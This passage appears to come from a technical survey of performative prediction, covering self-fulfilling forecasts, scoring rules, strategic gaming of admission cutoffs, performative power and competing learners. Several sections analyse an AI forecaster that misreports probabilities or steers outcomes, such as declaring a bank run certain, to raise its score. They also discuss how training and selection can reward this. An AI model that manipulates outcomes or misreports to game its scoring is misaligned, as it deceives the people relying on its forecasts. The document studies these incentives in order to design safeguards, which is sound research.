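Suppose that candidate A in an election benefits when the forecast shows a gap between rivals B and C, perhaps because supporters of the weaker rival give up. A's chance of winning is 0.5 plus a fifth of the forecast gap, and B and C always share the rest equally. The only forecast that comes true gives A, B and C chances of 50, 25 and 25 percent. Under the quadratic rule, the best-paid forecaster behaves differently:

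| Candidate | Forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52.3 percent | 52.3 percent |
| B | 29.5 percent | 23.9 percent |
| C | 18.2 percent | 23.9 percent |

The forecaster is right about A but invents a gap between the rivals, because the gap makes A's victory more likely and the race easier to predict. When the invented gap is small, the forecaster's loss is proportional to the square of the gap, but the gain is proportional to the gap itself.

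Another scoring rule could punish this particular misreport more severely, but no rule can do so everywhere. The honest payment G can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the triangle of possible forecasts. A forecaster can misreport by moving the report along a contour line, where honest forecasts would all earn the same. The penalty, relative to the steepness of the slope, depends on how sharply the contour bends. At least one contour goes around a sizable circle in the middle of the triangle, so contours can't bend sharply everywhere. For any given rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find a nearly straight stretch of contour and construct a response f that moves the outcome uphill as the report moves along that stretch. For weak responses, no rule can exclude an error of at least about 0.013 times the maximum strength of the response.

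That is a small lower bound, and ordinary rules can do much worse. To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule with five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and computed the best-paid forecast for each, but stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the forecast and the true chances was 0.100, and in a quarter of them it was above 0.138. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared errors. On this scale, the coin's forecast is off by 0.094.)

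The error was more closely related to how far the honest forecast lay from even odds than to how strongly the outcome responded. That makes sense because a forecaster gains more by exaggerating when there is a clear favorite. The average is a poor guide to real forecasts, because random matrices generated the responses and few publications influence events that much.

### A bank run with three honest forecasts

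Even an honest forecaster may have a choice. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. The table compares them with two dishonest ones.

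| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 8.2 percent | 0.078 |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.09 |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 0.24 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.09 |
| 100 percent | 94.6 percent | 0.054 |

Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster earns the same for a forecast of 10 percent as for one of 90 percent, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. A forecaster free to choose any report does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain.

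An honest forecast that lies between two others, such as 60 percent here, never earns the most under a strictly proper rule, because the honest payment G is convex. The exponential rule above pays the most for the highest honest forecast, and its mirror image pays the most for the lowest. Whoever picks the rule therefore also picks what is likely to happen to the bank, and has to know in advance whether the highest or the lowest honest forecast is the desirable one.

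If the newspaper instead keeps changing its forecast to the probability that the previous forecast produced, the result depends on the starting forecast. Forecasts that start at 59 percent fall to 10 percent, while those that start at 61 percent rise to 90 percent. Although this process can still end in a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues consider it safer than paying for the best score because it doesn't select a forecast for any purpose.

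The coin poses no such problem, because only one forecast would come true. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post that preceded the paper, one participant objected to calling such a forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another participant conceded that the term should perhaps require at least two forecasts that would come true, and that the case with only one is probably safer.

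As Perdomo's example showed, a forecast can be accurate but uninformative. He also proves that one can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. He counts predictions as accurate if they satisfy outcome indistinguishability, which means that they pass a set of statistical tests against real outcomes.

### Causal and evidential reasoners

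The two solutions of the oracle game also correspond to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by the effects it would have, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what the agent should expect after learning that they have done it.

The theories agree when publishing the forecast changes the event, as in the bank run. Both kinds of reasoner take the readers' response into account and announce that a run is certain. The theories differ when the forecast is linked to the outcome without causing it. Suppose a mint correctly predicts what the forecaster will say and sets the coin's bias accordingly the night before. The chance of heads is still 0.6 + 0.2p, but the forecast can no longer change the bias.

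An evidential reasoner reports 83.3 percent, because a forecaster who makes this report should expect the highest payment. A causal reasoner treats the bias as settled and wants to report it correctly. It is in the same position as a learner facing people who act on the model they expect, so only 75 percent still looks best to a forecaster who knows it is about to report it. Philosophers call such a choice ratifiable, and Oesterheld and colleagues observe that the ratifiable forecasts are the Nash equilibria of the oracle game. They add that a causal theory that treats beliefs themselves as choices, discussed by the philosopher Hilary Greaves in 2013, would also lead to these equilibria.

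### Training that holds the outcome fixed

A forecaster needn't reason about any of this to end up at one solution or the other, because its training can settle the matter. Suppose that an AI publishes a forecast p, observes the outcome Y, and then adjusts p to reduce the squared error (Y − p)². To find the direction of the adjustment, the standard method computes the slope of the error with respect to p while treating Y as a constant. On average the slope is

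2(p − f(p))

which is zero only when the forecast comes true. At 83.3 percent, training pushes the coin's forecast down, and at 70 percent it pushes the forecast up. The steering term never enters, because the calculation ignores the effect of p on Y. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this with an operation from machine-learning software, the stop-gradient, which leaves a number unchanged but treats it as constant in the calculation of slopes.

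Other training methods push the AI toward the optimal forecast. In reinforcement learning, for example, the AI can try various forecasts and become more likely to repeat those that score well. It then learns that 83.3 percent scores higher than 75 percent, without needing to learn why. Two AIs trained on the same coin with the same scoring rule can therefore learn different forecasts if their training algorithms use the scores differently.

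Holding outcomes fixed doesn't guarantee convergence. For gradient training, Oesterheld and colleagues prove only that a forecast will reach a self-fulfilling one if it starts close enough and the response there is weak enough. They also compare forecasters who learn over many rounds with a rival who knows the true chance f(p) in every round but not the outcome. If f is continuous and the scores are well behaved, the forecaster's average shortfall against this rival tends to zero if and only if its average error does. This test is stricter than the one for stable mixtures, which compares the learner with a single fixed alternative.

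Selecting forecasters by score after training can undo the effect of holding outcomes fixed during training. Suppose a company trains many forecasters with stop-gradients, lets each publish forecasts for a while, and keeps the one with the highest total score. One has a flaw that makes it always state a chance 25 percent further from even odds than its data suggest. For the coin, it states exactly 83.3 percent. Its average loss is 0.1833, against 0.1875 for an honest forecaster, so the company tends to keep it. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search over training algorithms, which would eventually select algorithms that optimize the score directly.

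This selection is weak for the coin, because the company would need about 29,000 tosses per forecaster for the difference in average loss to reach twice its standard error. The effect also requires that each candidate's own forecasts influence the outcomes the company scores it on. If the company scores all candidates on the same old records, exaggeration brings no advantage.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build this precaution into their design for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict without pursuing goals. They forbid any training signal that rewards or ranks predictors for the consequences of deploying their answers. The ban also covers choosing among saved versions of the model, and that choice may depend only on a fixed dataset. It can't rule out that a model develops goals by accident. For that case, they argue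 separately that harmful goals would require a rare pattern of coordinated errors.

### Paying only for the error

One can change what the forecaster earns instead of how it is trained. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes charging the forecaster only for its squared error, not for the variance of the outcome, which removes its reason to steer the outcome.

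The difficulty is that nobody knows the true chance, but it is possible to estimate the squared error without bias if the same forecast applies to several outcomes. With two tosses, their formula reduces to

(Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p)

Since the tosses are independent, the average of this product is (f(p) − p)². A single pair of tosses gives a very noisy estimate, but this doesn't change which forecast is best on average. For the coin, the expected charge is zero at 75 percent and 0.0044 at 83.3 percent. A forecaster who foresees the response now also reports 75 percent, so the Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem for three or more outcomes, which covers only payments that depend on a single outcome.

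For the bank run, all three honest forecasts would carry no penalty, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer any of them. But a particular bank either suffers a run this month or doesn't, which leaves no second outcome to multiply by. The method suits a forecast that covers many similar cases, such as the default rate in a group of borrowers.

Boeken and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts. Suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 1/2, and that distancing always prevents one. No unconditional forecast can then be right. The forecaster can instead give two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none. Both remain correct whatever officials do, because the forecasts affect the outbreak only through the officials' decision.

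Paying for conditional forecasts is harder, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. In an example that the paper adapts from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 and 25 percent. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the better action and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts the better action's chance at 20 percent, the decision-maker takes the other one, so the lie is never checked and the expected squared error falls to 0.1875.

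Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general remove a forecaster's incentive to influence the decision-maker's action. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, one solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to affect the choice of action. Another is to have several forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that zero-sum competition removes the incentive.

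### Who chooses among honest forecasts

None of these payments determines which of several honest forecasts to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary code outside the predictor. Before releasing a forecast, the code checks whether the predictor would still give that forecast given its release (p = f(p)). If several forecasts pass, the code chooses among them by written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as a preference for the safer one. For the bank, that preference would select 10 percent. The code then acts as a leader that can choose only among the Nash equilibria of the oracle game. If no forecast passes, the code can release one that comes close.

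Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, wants to remove the choice between self-fulfilling answers. He argues that choosing one is already an act, and that a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion it has. To leave the oracle no discretion, he has it report the smallest range that includes both the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer and every chance that could result if readers acted on the range or any part of it.

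For simple questions, Heitzig proves that this range runs from the chance under silence to the forecast that repeated correction from there would reach. He assumes a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, and people's reaction to a range is never more extreme than their reactions to the single numbers in it. If the chance of a bank run is 30 percent when the newspaper prints nothing, the answer is "10 to 30 percent", and if it is 70 percent, "70 to 90 percent". Heitzig also describes a version that must include every self-fulfilling forecast. For this bank it would give "10 to 90 percent", which is much less informative.

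The oracle can't simply publish the 30 percent, because the chance of a run falls to 24.6 percent once readers have seen that number. But to compute the range, it has to know how people would react to silence and to many ranges it never publishes. Only the published answer can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions among the open problems.

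## Manipulation by the population and steering by the learner

The literature on performative prediction uses "manipulation" for both gaming and steering, which raise different questions. Gaming means that people change their data to get a better prediction, as when families buy books that no one reads to influence a school's prediction. Steering, as before, is the learner's influence on the population. For example, a forecaster might manipulate the outcome by announcing a bank run for its own benefit.

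Gaming is part of the population's best response, which both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria require, so it can occur at either. Steering requires a learner that accounts for how the population will respond to its model, as a Stackelberg leader does and a player in the simultaneous game does not. It is only partly right to conclude that a learner with a stable model can be gamed but never steers the population.

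### A cutoff that people can reach by gaming

Suppose a school admits applicants by their test scores. Ability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and applicants with an ability of at least 0.5 are qualified. An honest score equals ability. Applicants can inflate their scores at a cost proportional to the increase. An increase of 0.2 costs as much as admission is worth, so nobody inflates their score by more than that.

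If the school sets the cutoff at 0.5, everyone whose ability is between 0.3 and 0.5 inflates their score to 0.5, and the school wrongly admits 20 percent of all applicants. If it sets the cutoff at 0.7, applicants with abilities between 0.5 and 0.7 inflate their scores and get in, while those below 0.5 can't raise theirs far enough. The school makes no errors, so this cutoff is optimal. It is also stable, because a school that took the scores as given would have no errors to correct.

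*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the general rule that the optimal cutoff of this kind is the best cutoff without gaming plus the largest score increase that people are willing to make. If rejected applicants had an alternative worth half as much as admission, they would inflate their scores by at most 0.1, and the optimal cutoff would be 0.6.

The school has other stable cutoffs besides 0.7. At a cutoff τ between 0.5 and 0.7, everyone with an ability between τ − 0.2 and τ displays a score of exactly τ. As shares of all applicants, this group consists of

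qualified: τ − 0.5

unqualified: 0.7 − τ

The school can't tell them apart, so it has to admit or reject the whole group. If it takes the scores as given, it prefers to admit them when at least half are qualified, which happens when τ is 0.6 or more. Every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 is therefore stable. If the school measures scores in hundredths, starts with a cutoff of 0.5 and keeps retraining, it will raise the cutoff by 0.01 each time until it reaches 0.6.

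| Cutoff | Stable | Optimal | Wrongly admitted | Who inflates their score | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | no | 20 percent | 20 percent, all unqualified | 0 |
| 0.6 | yes | no | 10 percent | 10 percent unqualified, 10 percent qualified | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | yes | yes | none | 20 percent, all qualified | 0.2 |

In every row, one applicant in five inflates their score, and together these applicants spend the same amount. The cutoff only determines which applicants do so. At 0.7, gaming even helps the school, because only qualified applicants are willing to inflate their scores enough to get in.

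### The burden on qualified applicants

The last column of the table shows the social burden, which is the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. The measure comes from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). If admission is worth 1, each hundredth of a point added to a score costs 0.05, and the burden in the example is 5(τ − 0.5)².

Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy and social burden rise together under fairly general conditions. They assume that it costs more to look more likely to be qualified, and nothing to look less so. Every decision rule is then equivalent to a cutoff, and any cutoff more accurate than the naive one (here 0.5) also places a higher burden on qualified people. Under further continuity assumptions, the Nash equilibrium cutoffs form an interval, as in the example, with the Stackelberg cutoff at its upper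 end. The optimal rule therefore has the highest burden of all the stable rules, which Milli and colleagues regard as a reason to prefer the other Nash equilibria.

An institution has to weigh that reason against the errors. Lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6 removes three quarters of the burden, but one applicant in ten then gets a place without being qualified. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whom a wrong decision harms. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their data, but aid that goes to people who game the system is unavailable to others. Milli and colleagues recommend a cutoff between the naive and the Stackelberg one in such cases. They also suggest that an institution start with the naive cutoff and raise it gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for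 instance, traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

Commitment doesn't always increase the burden. Frankel and Kartik's designer reduces gaming by committing to give manipulable data less weight, and Braverman and Garg's university does so by committing to admit by lottery. The school's commitment burdens qualified applicants because the school protects itself by raising the admission threshold instead of giving the score less weight.

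The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same abilities, but raising a score costs them one and a half times as much. At a cutoff of 0.6, the burden is 0.05 for the first group and 0.075 for the second. At 0.7, it is 0.2 and 0.3, so the gap grows from 0.025 to 0.1. The higher cutoff also no longer classifies everyone correctly. Members of the second group find it worthwhile to raise their scores by at most 0.133, so the school rejects those with abilities between 0.5 and 0.567, who are 13 percent of the group's qualified members.

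Milli and colleagues prove that the gap always widens with the cutoff when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. They find a similar effect when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have less favorable features. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If gaining each point costs every borrower the same, a lender that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming increases the burden on black borrowers more than on white borrowers. The scores and repayments are real data, but the costs are assumed, and the study did not observe how borrowers responded to a change in the cutoff.

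### When some people don't respond

So far, every applicant has known the cutoff and responded in the way that was best for them. People are less consistent in practice. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, in which an app imitated a digital lender and rewarded participants if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the prediction formula tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but their responses varied widely. Those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction.

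Suppose that 10 percent of the school's applicants, at every level of ability, never inflate their scores. A cutoff of 0.7 then wrongly rejects the honest applicants with abilities between 0.5 and 0.7, who make up 2 percent of all applicants. Since nobody else has a score in that range, a school that takes the scores as given would expect a cutoff of 0.5 to remove every error. But once the school adopts that cutoff, unqualified applicants start inflating their scores to 0.5, and the error rate rises to 18 percent.

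The cutoff of 0.7 is still optimal, but now no cutoff is stable. A school that retrains from 0.5 climbs to 0.6 in small steps, falls back to 0.5 and starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable cutoffs disappear whenever some people respond perfectly and others, chosen at random, never respond, however small the second group is. The Nash and Stackelberg equilibria therefore coincide at 0.7 only under an assumption that is unlikely to hold exactly. In their noisy-response model, a cutoff that is at least locally stable exists even if some people never respond.

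A school that overestimates gaming can also do needless harm. Suppose that 60 percent of applicants never inflate their scores. The best cutoff is 0.5, which gives an error rate of 8 percent and no social burden. A school that expects everyone to game the test sets the cutoff at 0.7, which raises the error rate to 12 percent and the burden to 0.2. This illustrates why the standard assumption of perfect rationality leads to the highest burden, as Jagadeesan and colleagues found. Their result compares all populations in which nobody puts more effort into gaming than acceptance is worth and nobody loses their place when the cutoff is lowered.

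### How far a learner can steer

The school also steers when it raises its cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.6, equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants display the same score, so no rule based on those scores has an error rate below 10 percent. At 0.7, the unqualified applicants give up, the qualified ones move to a higher score, and the two groups become easy to separate. The school changed what the applicants displayed rather than getting better at reading a given set of scores, and it could do so only because they were willing to game the test.

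How much a learner can gain in this way depends on how much it can change people's data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner call this its performative power. For each person u, let z(u) be the person's current data and z_f(u) the data that would result if the firm took action f, such as deploying a different model. Performative power is then

P = the maximum over f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

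where the average is over people and over any chance in their responses. The investigator chooses the population, the possible actions and the measure of distance. For a video platform, for example, the people could be creators, with distance measuring how much their videos change, or viewers, with distance measuring how much time they spend on radical content.

Suppose nobody has inflated a score yet, and let distance be the change in the displayed score. Any single cutoff between 0.2 and 1 moves 20 percent of applicants by an average of 0.1, so the school's performative power is 0.02. If the school knew each applicant's ability and could set a personal cutoff 0.2 above that ability, it could move everyone by 0.2, making its power ten times as large. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that full personalization maximizes a firm's power in strategic classification. Competition between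 firms can reduce that power.

Performative power limits what a learner can gain from foresight. Let K be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound is easiest to derive for a learner who currently deploys a stable model θˢ and considers switching to an optimal model θ*:

PR(θˢ) = DPR(θˢ, θˢ) ≤ DPR(θˢ, θ*) ≤ DPR(θ*, θ*) + KP = PR(θ*) + KP

The first inequality holds because θˢ is the best fit to its own data. The second holds because switching to θ* changes people's data by at most P on average, and each unit of change affects the loss by at most K. In the general theorem, the learner fits its model to data from any earlier deployment, and the bound is

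PR(fitted model) ≤ PR(θ*) + 4KP

The factor of 4 arises because the data of any two models can be up to 2P apart, and the proof compares the data of two models twice.

For the coin, let the distance between two outcomes be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Starting from the stable model, a learner that keeps its forecasts between 0 and 100 percent can move the bias from 0.25 to anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3. It can therefore change the outcome of at most 5 percent of tosses, so P = 0.05. A changed outcome changes the squared loss by at most 1, so K = 1. The learner can therefore gain at most 0.05 from foresight, and it gains 0.0042.

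The bound is most useful when power is close to zero, because the learner then loses almost nothing by fitting its model to current data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner compare such a learner to a price-taker, a seller too small to influence the market price. High power doesn't imply a large gain. For instance, if deployment shifts the mean of an outcome but not its noise, a learner may have great power over the outcome and still gain nothing from steering.

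### A measurement in online search

Performative power is a maximum over a firm's possible actions, so the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on it. An investigator can therefore establish a lower bound without knowing the firm's goals or how its algorithms work. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner first applied this idea to an existing estimate for search advertising. Placing an ad in the first slot instead of the second raised its click rate by 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21 percent.

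In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment using a browser extension they had built. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension intercepted the results page, picked an arrangement at random (sometimes the original), and applied it before the participant saw the page. The delay was about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

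Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The analysis excluded clicks from each participant's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behavior, and clicks on pages the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

| Change to the Google results page | Relative loss of clicks for the demoted result |
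|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44 percent |
| First result moved to third place | 63 percent |
| Second result moved to third place | 39 percent |
| First result moved to second place, with ads and shopping boxes added | 66 percent |

In the first row, the result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent, so Google can redirect at least 19 clicks per 100 searches away from the result it originally ranked first. Moving that result to third place raises the lower bound to 27. The last row covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total. On Bing, moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 53 percent, but this estimate is based on only a few hundred clicks.

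The experiment addresses a question from a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own comparison shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sketch how to turn their measurement into an estimate of the effect on a competing service. Suppose that Google supplies 80 percent of the service's incoming traffic, and that 70 percent of those visits occur when the service is among the top two results. If demotion costs it about 53 percent of the affected clicks, Google can redirect

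0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30 percent

of its traffic. The 70 percent is purely hypothetical, so the result shows how the method works and isn't an estimate for any actual company.

Random assignment makes the effects on clicks credible for these participants, but the researchers recruited them personally, so they may not be typical. The Commission had reported a similar loss in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places, which makes this less of a concern. The experiment also altered individual pages at random, not the search engine as a whole. If Google made its ranking worse for everyone, users might learn to scroll further or switch to a competitor. And a large effect on clicks doesn't establish that Google uses its power to make users more predictable, or that it would gain by doing so.

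### Whether stability excludes manipulation

The claim that stable models don't manipulate is partly correct, because a learner with a stable model doesn't give up any accuracy on the current data to influence people. But at the coin's optimal model, the learner accepts an error in its forecast because the forecast moves the coin. A model that keeps missing in a direction that makes outcomes more predictable is therefore a warning sign of steering, although the error can also be an honest mistake.

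The absence of a misfit proves much less, because a stable model may influence people just as strongly. In the loan version of the coin, if the lender forecasts a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone, the weaker applicants repay 30 percent of the time. They repay 25 percent of the time under the stable model and 23.3 percent under the optimal one. Three quarters of the optimal model's harm to weaker applicants therefore also occurs under the stable model, where the lender has no incentive to steer.

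A learner can also steer by choosing among stable models, and the search experiment suggests that this choice may be wide. In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the first result received the most clicks on average. They conclude that all of these rankings are close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would support whichever order it had chosen. They did contain some evidence of relevance, since Google's original top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position. But a search engine would have to try other orders to discover this.

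The school's cutoff of 0.7 is an even clearer case. A school that foresees gaming picks this cutoff to change what applicants do, yet it passes every test of stability. An auditor who checks only whether the model fits its own data can't distinguish this school from one that has never thought about gaming and has found no errors to correct. To detect steering, the auditor would need to know how the data would look under other cutoffs, or why the school chose this one.

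### When steering helps people

Steering has a bad reputation partly because of who does it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner quote a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that accuses Amazon of deliberately steering shoppers away from certain offers. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner mention that platforms might recommend addictive videos to increase viewing. But they stress that power and harm are different concepts, and that an argument that power causes harm has to specify what people lose.

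Some predictions are meant to change the outcome, such as the dropout warnings that Wisconsin's schools receive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if the warnings work, they should be partly self-defeating, because students with a high predicted risk get help and stay in school.

Suppose schools give more help to students with higher predicted risks, so each student's chance of dropping out falls by 0.6 times the forecast. The table compares the stable forecast with the one that minimizes squared error after accounting for this effect.

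| Chance of dropping out without help | Stable forecast and true chance | Optimal forecast | True chance under the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 25 percent | 31.8 percent | 20.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 56.3 percent | 54.5 percent | 57.3 percent |

For the first student, the stable model is worse than the optimal one. The optimal forecast exaggerates the risk, which brings the student more help and lowers the chance of dropping out by about four percentage points. For the second student, the optimal forecast understates the risk, so the student gets less help and becomes slightly more likely to drop out. In both cases the learner pushes the outcome away from even odds. This helps the first student and harms the second, but the learner's loss includes neither the benefit nor the harm.

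A school that wants fewer dropouts should therefore not rely on accuracy as the learner's objective. It could add the number of dropouts to the objective, since a learner can steer toward any goal that depends on the data. But the learner would then have an incentive to exaggerate every student's risk, and teachers could no longer tell from the forecasts who needs help most. Conditional forecasts, which give each student's risk with and without help, would leave the decision about help to the school.

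The same issue arises with the admissions test if applicants raise their scores by learning instead of cheating. Suppose that an increase in the score reflects an equal increase in ability. At a cutoff of 0.5, applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5 study until they are qualified, and 70 percent of all applicants end up qualified. At a cutoff of 0.7, only those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 study. They were already qualified, so the share of qualified applicants stays at 50 percent. The school makes no errors at either cutoff, so both are stable and optimal. A school that cares only about accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the cutoff of 0.5, although it leads an additional fifth of applicants to become qualified.

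## Several learners facing one population

Most populations respond to more than one model. Travel times depend on the advice of several navigation services, and a student who polishes an application usually sends it to several universities. Each learner's data depend on its rivals' models as well as its own, which can limit how far any one learner steers the population. With several learners, "Nash equilibrium" can also mean an equilibrium among the learners, not only one between a learner and the population.

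### Equilibria among learners

Suppose two learners deploy θ₁ and θ₂. Let D₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the data that the first learner then observes, and let L₁(Q, θ₁) be its expected loss on data Q. Narang and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. For the first learner, they require

stable: L₁(D₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁) ≤ L₁(D₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁′)

Nash: L₁(D₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁) ≤ L₁(D₁(θ₁′, θ₂), θ₁′)

for every alternative model θ₁′. The second learner has to meet the same condition, and with more learners, θ₂ stands for the models of all the rivals. In a stable equilibrium, no learner can fit its current data better. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can lower its loss by switching models, even after the population has responded to the switch.

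A learner in this Nash equilibrium leads the population but not its rivals, because it expects people to respond to a new model and rivals to keep their old ones. The population is not a player in this game, but we can add it as one that chooses at the same time as the learners. If its best responses are unique, the Nash equilibria of the larger game are the stable equilibria, by the same substitution as with one learner. So anyone comparing two results about "Nash equilibria" has to check whether the population is a player in each game.

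### A coin with several forecasters

Let n learners forecast the same coin, and let their average forecast move it:

q = μ + ε(θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n

Learner i's loss is still 1/4 − 2qθᵢ + θᵢ², but raising θᵢ now moves q only 1/n times as much as before. If the rivals' forecasts stay fixed, the slope of the loss is

2(θᵢ − q) − 2(ε/n)θᵢ

which is zero at θᵢ = q/(1 − ε/n). This value is the same for every learner, so in equilibrium they all choose the same θ, and q = μ + εθ. Substituting gives

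θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/n)

A single learner who expected only a fraction 1/n of the true response would settle at the same θ. That learner would be mistaken, whereas each of the n learners here is right about its own influence. With μ = ε = 0.2, the equilibria are:

| Learners | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | True chance | Loss per learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 83.3 percent | 76.7 percent | 0.1833 |
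| 2 | 0.286 | 78.6 percent | 75.7 percent | 0.1847 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 76.3 percent | 75.3 percent | 0.1863 |
| 20 | 0.253 | 75.3 percent | 75.1 percent | 0.1872 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 75 percent | 75 percent | 0.1875 |

Competition makes the forecasts more accurate but raises every learner's loss. When one learner exaggerates its forecast, the coin becomes more predictable, which benefits all the learners, but only that learner's loss includes the error from exaggerating. Two learners would do best to agree on a forecast of 0.333, which gives each a loss of 0.1833. But if one then lowers its forecast to 0.292, its own loss falls to 0.1819 and the other's rises to 0.1861.

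The same thing happens when only one of two learners has foresight. The learner that just retrains has a loss of 0.1857, which is lower than the 0.1865 of the learner that anticipates the coin's response. Each learner still does better with foresight than without it. If the learner with foresight lacked it, its loss would be 0.1875, and if the other learner also had foresight, both losses would fall to 0.1847.

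### What the learners need to find an equilibrium

To find a stable equilibrium, the learners can all keep retraining. For learner i, let ρᵢ measure how strongly its data respond to changes in all the models, relative to the curvature of its loss. Narang and colleagues prove that if

ρ = √(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1

there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Farina and Perdomo point out that this condition becomes harder to meet as the number of learners grows. How much harder depends on how the learners share their influence. For the coin, each ρᵢ is ε/√n, so ρ equals ε however many learners there are. If the coin responded to the sum of the forecasts instead of the average, ρ would be nε, and five learners would already reach the threshold of 1.

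Narang and colleagues' conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium are stricter. They require ρ below 1/2 and add a condition on steering. Suppose the model each learner is scored on is fixed, and the learner chooses only the model that shapes the data. For any two combinations of such choices, the change in each learner's choice times the change in the slope of its loss, summed over all learners, must never be negative. With one learner, this means the loss is convex in the model that shapes the data. With several election forecasters, the condition holds if each forecaster's own forecast affects its data sufficiently more than its rivals' forecasts do.

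The information learners need also depends on the method they use. Retraining requires only current data. Under the stricter conditions, learners can find the Nash equilibrium by trying slightly altered models and observing only their own losses, but the number of rounds this takes can grow with the square of the number of parameters. If responses are linear, learners that know how their own models change their data need far fewer rounds. They don't have to know their rivals' effects separately, because current data already reflect them. Learners that don't know their own effects can estimate them by making small random changes to their models while they optimize.

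### Two ride-hailing companies

The main experiment by Narang and colleagues simulates price competition between Uber and Lyft at 11 locations in Boston. Base demand comes from a public dataset of rides, but the researchers assumed that a company that raises its prices by 50 percent loses 75 percent of its rides, and that half of the lost rides go to its rival. For price levels from $10 to $30, they compared both equilibria with the prices that are best for the two companies together.

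At the Nash equilibrium, the companies achieved about 87 percent of the joint maximum at every price level. At the stable equilibrium they achieved less, and the percentage fell as the price level rose. Lyft, which had less base demand, gained more than Uber when both moved from the stable to the Nash equilibrium.

A small example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose two identical companies add surcharges of x₁ and x₂ dollars to a base fare, and the first then sells 100 − 20x₁ + 10x₂ rides. The table includes only income from the surcharge, as the simulation does.

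| | Surcharge | Rides per company | Income per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum | $5.00 | 50 | $250 |
| Nash equilibrium | $3.33 | 67 | $222 |
| Stable equilibrium | $10.00 | 0 | $0 |

The Nash equilibrium reaches 89 percent of the joint maximum, close to the simulated figure. The stable equilibrium is a very poor outcome because a company that takes demand as given keeps raising its price until it has no passengers left. In the simulation, a penalty on large price changes prevents this, so the low value of the stable equilibrium there depends partly on the chosen strength of that penalty.

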